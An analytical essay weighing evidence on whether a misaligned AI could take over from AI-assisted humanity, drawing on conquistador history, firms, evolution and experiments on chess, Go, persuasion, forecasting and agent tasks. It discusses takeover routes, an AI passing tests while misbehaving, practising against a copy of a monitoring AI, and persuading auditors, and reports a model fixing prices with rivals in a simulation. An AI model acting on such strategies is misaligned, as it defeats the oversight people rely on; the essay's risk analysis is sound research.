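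But the computing result describes what a machine can do with unlimited time. Someone with a pencil could in principle carry out the roughly 200 billion operations a large language model might need to produce one word, but at ten seconds per operation this would take over 60,000 years. Two systems that have both passed the threshold can therefore differ very widely in speed.

If individual reasoning explains most of human dominance, an AI that reasons far better than people might gain a similar advantage over them. If culture explains most of it, being smarter than any one person matters less, because the AI has to compete with everything people have learned together. But AI could also be better at passing knowledge on. Suppose a technique has 20 steps and learners get each one right 95% of the time. Only 36% of them will get the whole technique right, compared with 98% if they get each step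 right 99.9% of the time. Copying a trained model transfers everything in it exactly and takes hours at most, while a surgeon needs more than a decade of training.

Exact copies of an AI also repeat each other's mistakes, and people can copy the AI that works for them just as easily. The biggest weakness of the ape comparison is that chimpanzees didn't design humans and had no humans on their side. The comparison is therefore more informative about people without AI than about people who have AI helping them.

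### Conquest by small forces

In the early sixteenth century, a few small European expeditions took control of large territories and trade routes. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that a small AI might take over without overwhelmingly better technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he attacked ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders had somewhat better weapons and more experience of strategy and diplomacy from earlier conquests. They won even though they knew little about the places they were invading and often fought each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that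 had come to arrest him.

These numbers are roughly right for the Europeans. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, gives Cortés 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. But by Kokotajlo's own figures, Europeans were only about 1% of the army that made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. About 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Matthew Restall reports in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

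In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the Aztec Empire a "blatant falsehood". Their most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcaltecs supplied experienced soldiers, food, local knowledge and a refuge. Carballo explains that they took the risk because Mexican empires usually taxed defeated cities and let them govern themselves, so they had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed.

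The conquest of Mexico therefore suggests that a small group can end up in charge of a much larger coalition whose members misjudge what the group wants. It is poor evidence that a few hundred people can defeat millions. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. He suggests in his original essay that people with AI advisers might defeat other people, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers, which would not require an army of robots.

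Disease also helped Cortés, though historians disagree about how much. Robert McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, dates the arrival of smallpox to April or May 1520, with the force sent to arrest Cortés. It reached Tenochtitlan that September or October. McCaa rejects both the claim that the epidemic was mild and the claim that it killed half the population. The epidemic killed the emperor Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the capital and then ruled for only 80 days. So many other rulers died that, according to Cortés, native leaders asked him to choose their replacements.

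After readers raised disease as an objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped this qualification after reading three history books. In a comment on a copy of the essay, he argues that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, by contrast, says smallpox mattered as much as weapons and strategy.

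Kokotajlo is right that equal losses from smallpox would have left the ratio between the two native armies unchanged. But the Aztecs lost Cuitlahuac, who had just beaten Cortés, and McCaa notes that his young successor had no chance to secure the loyalty of subject towns by force. Before smallpox reached the capital, Cortés had tried to rule it through a captive emperor and failed, and his army had fled at night with heavy losses. Pizarro also arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, and Spain needed another forty years to secure control of Peru.

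Much of Kokotajlo's case depends on Albuquerque, because he had no help from an epidemic. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (Roger Lee de Jesus, 2021) confirms that Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. He had around 1,700 Portuguese soldiers at the final capture of Goa and 1,500 at Melaka, as well as local auxiliaries. But these were attacks from the sea, and few Asian states had a navy. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year. In 1547 a Portuguese force of about 1,800 faced 5,000 Gujarati soldiers near Broach, and its commander withdrew towards the boats when he saw that the enemy was trying to draw his men inland.

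The old accounts are also unreliable about the size of enemy forces. Chroniclers wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held the city of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus estimates that there were at most 5,000 attackers, against about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army. Even without counting the local soldiers, this reduces the odds from about 800 to one to less than 40 to one.

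The Portuguese advantage faded as others acquired similar weapons. China copied captured Portuguese guns and defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522, and in 1546 an official counted more than 130 Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin. The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that military innovation was ever the main cause of European expansion. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states.

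If we look only at famous conquests, small forces seem more successful than they were, because other such expeditions failed. When someone asked after his talk how many had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico.

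A misaligned AI would probably face a harder task than Cortés did, for two reasons. It would at first depend on computers and power stations that people control, whereas the Aztecs could not attack Spain. People would also have other AI systems on their side, and the Aztecs had no Spaniards on theirs. But an AI might have an advantage in diplomacy, because it would know far more about people than Cortés knew about Mexico.

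### Intelligence and leadership among people

Barak and Edelman conclude that societies do not choose their leaders mainly for intellect. They dispute the idea that intelligence brings power, which implies that the most powerful people should be exceptionally intelligent, using Swedish army test scores from *Who Becomes a Politician?* by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017). Mayors averaged about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean and members of parliament about 0.7. Politicians and the heads of large firms scored below doctors and economists.

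The test is badly suited to showing whether leaders are exceptional. The army recorded scores from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so nobody could score more than two standard deviations above the mean. The data therefore could not have shown top executives averaging three standard deviations above the mean, as Barak and Edelman would expect if fast thinking were the key to leadership.

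A modest average can also hide a strong association between test scores and running a large firm. If chief executives' scores vary as much as everyone else's, the average of 0.85 for heads of large firms implies that a man with the top score is about 5.5 times as likely as an average man to run one. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) studied Swedish army tests and found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height.

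Even so, most very intelligent people have little power, and an AI might lack the charm and connections that help people become leaders. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation. They point out that being much smarter than a dog or a small child doesn't help much in persuading either to give up a bone or a toy. But people control dogs by other means, such as fences, leads and selective breeding.

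The main problem with the Swedish data is that people differ very little in some of the ways that would matter most for AI. Nobody in the sample could think a hundred times faster than anyone else or make a thousand copies of himself. Similarly, differences in strength among builders do little to predict which firm will build the most houses, yet machines much stronger than any builder transformed construction. But building firms own those machines, so the example suggests that superhuman ability can bring large gains, not that the machines themselves would end up with the power.

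### Firms and states

People have created organisations that can do things no individual can, such as designing an airliner or running a national health service. These organisations' goals can differ from human welfare. A company may pursue profit at the expense of its neighbours, and a state may pursue territory. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people built long before computers. If people have lived with such agents for centuries, perhaps they could live with capable AI too.

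The English East India Company is a hard case for this comparison because it shows that an organisation can be under someone's control and still dominate everyone else. Founded in 1600 to trade, it ruled Bengal after its victory at Plassey in 1757, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, after it ran short of money and asked for help, and the British government took over its territories in 1858. Britain regained control, but only after a century of company rule, and the people of India had little say at any stage.

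Companies may be easier to restrain than an AI because they consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents or leave, and managers can go to prison. A company also becomes harder to coordinate as it grows, since its members have their own interests. Copies of one AI might agree with each other far more than employees do, and they would not need wages or fear prison. States also depend on people, as soldiers, taxpayers and officials, which gives people some influence even over dictators, though automation could weaken that influence.

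Still, individuals rarely oversee a powerful organisation alone. Governments regulate companies, companies compete with each other, and alliances of states have defeated states that tried to dominate a continent. These checks are a closer analogy for AI-assisted humanity than a contest between one person and one machine. They have worked best when no single organisation was stronger than all the others combined.

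### Natural selection

Evolution by natural selection is an optimiser that works without foresight or any understanding of the problem. Random changes produce variation, and the variants that leave more copies become more common. Michael Baym and colleagues (2016) let bacteria spread across a large plate with increasing doses of an antibiotic. Within about 11 days, the bacteria had evolved to survive a thousand times the dose that stopped the original strain. Bacterial resistance to drugs caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019.

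Antibiotic-resistant bacteria overcome human plans without intelligence, because they exist in huge numbers and reproduce quickly. But an antibiotic stays the same while the bacteria change, and bacteria have not taken control of civilisation from people. A population of AI systems that copy themselves would be a more serious rival because it could combine selection with planning.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development already meets the conditions for evolution. AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armies that give AI more freedom may beat those that give it less. He expects this competition to favour, over time, AI that deceives people, seeks power and promotes its own spread. He calls such AI "selfish" in the sense that genes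 are selfish, which doesn't imply feelings.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like breeding animals. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and often choose docile ones. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and within six generations some young foxes sought human contact. Developers can likewise discard disobedient AI, and customers have reason to prefer AI that does what they ask.

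The comparison with breeding is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI. But breeders get what they select for, and developers can select only for behaviour they observe. An AI that behaves well only during tests would pass them as easily as one that always behaves well. Competition might also lead buyers to accept a less obedient system if it performed better. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest if people have already lost control over which systems get copied, but it is weaker as an explanation of how they would lose it.

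### Unequal rivals that coexist

Some critics use biology to argue that even a powerful misaligned AI would probably leave people alone. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually ignore the young, which would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues (2015) found that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts when among geladas and in only 25% otherwise. People usually avoid jellyfish, ignore most plankton, and protect bees because bees pollinate crops. The critics add that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to cooperate with people or avoid them, as well as to conquer them.

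Most pairs of species coexist, but most pairs do not want the same things. A standard model in ecology, the Lotka–Volterra model of competition, shows why this matters. Let K₁ be the size that population 1 would reach alone, K₂ the size that population 2 would reach alone, and α the harm that each member of population 2 does to population 1, compared with the harm that a member of population 1 does to its own population. Population 1 can recover from low numbers, with its rival at full size, only if

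$$\alpha < \frac{K_1}{K_2}$$

If two competing populations could grow equally large, the first can recover as long as each member of the second harms it less than each of its own members does. If the second could grow 100 times larger, each of its members must do less than a hundredth as much harm as a member of the first. Greater ability can therefore make coexistence harder, because an AI that found more ways to use land and energy could grow much larger. The model leaves out bargaining and deliberate restraint, either of which could protect people.

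Cooperation can also end when one side finds a substitute for the other. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities depended on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them, about three million were left. An AI that needed people to run power stations would have a reason to keep those people safe, but only until machines could do the work.

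The weaker side can also survive without keeping control. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the mass of all mammals, and that people and their livestock account for the rest. Thousands of wild mammal species survive, but people decide how much land those species can use.

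## Experiments that compare AI with people

Unlike the analogies with apes, conquistadors and trading companies, experiments compare AI systems with people directly, though usually at one narrow skill and under rules the organisers set. Games allow the cleanest comparisons, and some address a gap in the chess analogy. Magnus Carlsen is certain to beat an amateur when they start with equal pieces, but a misaligned AI would probably start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

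### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can even out a game by having the stronger side start without one of its pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, have trained versions of it to play with this handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the program started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two.

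Leela Chess Zero has since done well with larger handicaps. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The games were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. In early 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. His total score was 20–14 after a losing first day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

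People do much better when they have time to think. In November 2025, players at a Jerusalem chess club had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela kept playing at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once. The humans who faced it with an extra rook had an average rating of 2166, which is strong club level and far below the top 50. They still lost more games than they won, but Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in blitz. A gap of nearly 600 points is very large. In the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

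$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

points per game, which is about 0.03 when D is 600. At knight odds, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two slow games and lost one, as the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records.

Chess players usually count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. These values roughly measure how large the handicaps are.

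| Leela's handicap | Leela's material as a share of its opponent's | Opponent and speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 92% | Lenderman, 15 minutes | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 87% | Top-50 grandmasters, blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 87% | Club players and masters, 90 minutes | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | 83% | Xiong, blitz | Lost 14–20 |

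Even the largest of these handicaps leaves Leela with more than four-fifths of its opponent's material. A misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would be like a chess player with less than half a pawn. Chess therefore shows that great skill can overcome a moderate shortage of resources, but not that it can overcome an extreme one. Outside chess, however, an AI that started with very little could acquire more resources before attacking.

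Leela's success at odds also depends on human mistakes. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 at knight odds. In a forum thread about the match, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), one commenter says the program chooses the trickiest move instead of the strongest. It avoids exchanging pieces, because each exchange makes its shortage proportionally worse. With a rook missing, Leela has 34 points of material to its opponent's 39, or 87% as much. If each side then loses 25 points, Leela has 9 to 14, or 64% as much. In Jerusalem, the humans who won simplified into endgames, and all of them played their wins with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program.

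The commenter doubted that tricky play would work well against other engines. That doubt is relevant to a contest between a misaligned AI and AI-assisted humanity, because the people in these matches played without help. A club player who had an extra rook and could consult an ordinary chess engine would almost certainly beat Leela.

### Go with a two-stone handicap

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the series 2–1, although many experts had said even one win would be a success and some analysts had thought he might need six stones.

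Shin also had much more time. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with two stones.

Shin Jin-seo lost his first game against KataGo from a position in which computer analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how, in the second game, he steered the opening into a well-studied 53-move sequence that settled about a quarter of the board. This left KataGo with fewer chances to play something he had not foreseen. The argument that intelligence brings control is strongest where there are many possible strategies, and a player who is already ahead can sometimes reduce their number.

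Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and the commentator Park Jung-sang credited ten years of training with AI for the improvement in human play. But KataGo did not adapt to Shin, and Shin thought it took too few risks when behind. A program trained to exploit human mistakes, like the special versions of Leela, might have done better.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

An AI can be far better than any human on average and still have weaknesses that a poor player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go AI. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost even to human amateurs. In its most effective attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to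 save the stones. Human experts learned this attack and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

One might expect this to be easy to fix, since people can explain the trap to a beginner. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, though, the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computation as the defence had.
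- Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's training computation. It was less effective when the defender searched more positions before each move.
- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Variants of the same trap beat it too.

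Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself and may never meet certain kinds of opponent.

These results make it less likely that a misaligned AI would be free of exploitable faults, but they depend on the attackers' unusual advantage of being able to practise for as long as they liked against an unchanging copy of the program. A company might be able to do this with an AI that it had trained itself, if it knew that the AI was dangerous. It would be much harder against an escaped AI that kept changing.

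The same weakness could also help the misaligned AI. If people rely on AI to guard computer networks or monitor other AI systems, the misaligned AI could practise against a copy of the guard, if it had one. This might take only a small fraction of the defenders' computing power, which would partly offset the large difference in resources.

### Persuasion

An AI with few resources of its own could try to persuade people to use theirs on its behalf. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

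The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, none of the 275 people in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI average.

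Forty-three of the debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, they used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

When the AI had to write at roughly human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it had averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits cut its checkable claims per conversation from 37 to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The unrestricted AI therefore seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more material, not because it better understood what persuades people.

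In a final study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from human canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who rated the policies again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. A persuader that can talk to everyone every week could renew a fading effect only if people kept listening.

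Persuading someone to give up 21 pence is also very different from persuading an engineer to ignore a security rule. The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for payment, and they heard from only one side. In a political contest, the other side would have its own AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence its auditors. Auditors would know that it might be an adversary, and the experiments did not test whether knowing this helps people resist persuasion.

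### Forecasting

Forecasting tests a skill that any long-term plan needs. Organisers usually score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score, which is the average of

$$(p-o)^2$$

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101, where lower is better. That gap is about the same as between always giving the actual outcome a 72% chance and always giving it 68%. The institute extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to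 early 2028. In the summer of 2025 an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

AI has therefore come close to the best human forecasters without greatly surpassing them. There may be little room to surpass them by much, because even a perfect reasoner would make some errors on questions that depend partly on chance. These tournaments also ask about events that the forecaster can't influence, so they don't test how well it can predict responses to its own moves. A strategist has to do this, even when others are trying to mislead it.

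### Long tasks

To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR times skilled people on tasks that are mostly about software, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If h is the length of task that the AI completes half the time, the curve for its success rate on a task of length t has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

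METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.58. If the curve held at its extremes, the model would complete 22% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. The last figure is not reliable enough to take literally, since flaws in a few tasks could account for most failures at that level, but it does show how misleading a single horizon can be.

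Reliability matters more when failure has serious consequences. An AI that succeeds half the time and can make four independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. This is good enough for finding a mathematical proof, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. But a failed takeover attempt might alert people and lead them to shut the system down.

The estimates also become less certain as models improve. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, because the test set contained few tasks long enough for the model to fail. Later models have longer horizons, and METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Longer tests are expensive because METR has to find skilled people willing to spend days or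 weeks on each task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far models can get in taking over a simulated company network. The takeover requires a sequence of 32 connected steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

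The network had no active defenders, and the exercise did not penalise the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. It therefore measured persistence and technical skill against a target that did not respond. The results are still worrying for poorly defended organisations, but a well-defended one could detect an intruder partway through and cut off its access.

### Research without a fixed target

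METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, but much valuable work begins with deciding what would count as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent had about six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

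Both agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. However, the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One described the choice of methods as "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded that no signal would work after trying a few that did not.

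Most of the failures came from poor judgement. One agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small experiments, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but they added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

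Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The original authors might also have preferred their own approach, although the faults they described were much more serious than differences in taste. Developers have released stronger models since, so the test is best read as a record of what AI could do in mid-2026.

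Other evaluations have found AI better than human experts at AI research tasks scored by a fixed metric, such as making a small language model train faster. Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weak evidence of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

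The contrast between fixed and open-ended tasks matters for strategy, because someone trying to gain power over several years has to notice that a plan is failing without getting a score after each move. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weak at this. But the agents' own reviews had identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised. If developers can train agents to act on such criticism, the weakness may not last long.

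### Opponents who adapt

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on whether AI with long-term goals would be much better at strategy than people with AI advisers. The most relevant experiments would run for a long time and include opponents who learn and respond. The closest existing tests are competitive games and simulated businesses.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, beat the world champion team 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for several days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it at least once. The system did not learn during those games, so players could look for weaknesses in a fixed opponent. Most found none, though they had only a few days.

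The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because players negotiate in private and need allies to win. Meta's AI Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. But its opponents did not know that they were playing an AI. If they had known, they might have joined forces against it, as states have often done against a rising power.

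Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, gives an AI a longer task: running a simulated vending machine business, which involves finding suppliers, setting prices and keeping stock. In the first version, from February 2025, the best model started with $500 and ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried it made less. Some runs failed completely. In one, the model misread its delivery dates, concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

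A year later, in a harder version that simulates a full year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. It was reliably profitable, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. In another version, where several AI-run machines compete, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sold goods at a large markup to one that had run out of stock. This is strategic behaviour towards opponents who respond, but those opponents were other AI models in a small artificial market, without regulators or customers who might organise against the sellers.

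All these tests omit conditions that would matter in a contest with civilisation. The games have fixed rules and finish within hours, and the business tests compress a year into a simulation that the designers can restart. The human players had no AI to help them. A more informative experiment would set an AI with few resources against a larger team of people who have comparable AI, let both sides change their methods, and continue for months. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this.

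## Experiments on autonomy and restraint

Most people who have played against superhuman programs did so without AI help. In freestyle chess, however, players may use any help, including several chess engines at once. Some tournaments have matched these teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, against engines playing alone. The results show how much human direction helps or hinders a strong optimiser.

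### Chess teams of people and engines

Eight freestyle chess tournaments, in which people could play with computer help, offered $132,000 in prizes between 2005 and 2008. In a forum history, a player called Ozymandias (2019) recalls that amateurs did so well that people stopped assuming a grandmaster with a fast computer would win. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013, to grade the games of these human-computer teams, known as centaurs, and a similar number of performances by engines alone. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by the average size of mistakes.

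By 2014 the centaurs' advantage was small. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between centaurs and unaided engines, of which the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. This is a lead of about 40 points in the standard rating formula, and two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least that wide by chance about one time in ten. The centaurs also played White more often, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Against one private engine on powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

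Nickel says people helped by comparing chess engines' conflicting evaluations, choosing which positions to analyse further, and steering towards an opposing engine's known weaknesses. They also lost time operating the software and made slips. In one game, a player trusted several engines that evaluated a position as a draw, and missed a winning attack.

*"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains that engines later became too strong to benefit from this kind of human help. Choosing between engines is useful again because some work on quite different principles, but a program now makes the choice.

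People could therefore still add a little to chess engines 17 years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. This period may be shorter in fields where AI improves faster. But a player who lets the engine choose every move still gets the win. Players lose points by interfering with the engine's moves, and they can set the goal without doing that.

### People with AI against AI alone

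*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two was better alone.

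The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. Where AI was better alone, the teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. Where people were better alone, the teams beat both by 0.46. One of the studies shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
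| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad could overrule an AI that was right.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, and used AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 36th percentile of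 the better performer's results. The agents may have misread some studies, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern is the same as before in an almost entirely new set of experiments.

Human–AI teams might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn, for instance by telling them whether their decisions had been right. Teams did somewhat better in the experiments that gave such feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work.

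### Doctors and investors

In most medical trials, too, AI alone has outperformed doctors working with it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Better-designed cooperation can close much of this gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. These teams scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

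*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 101 American physicians on cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each physician wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The AI's help improved the plans, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they often left out its good suggestions. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have beaten both their actual scores and the AI's, evidently because they knew things that the AI missed.

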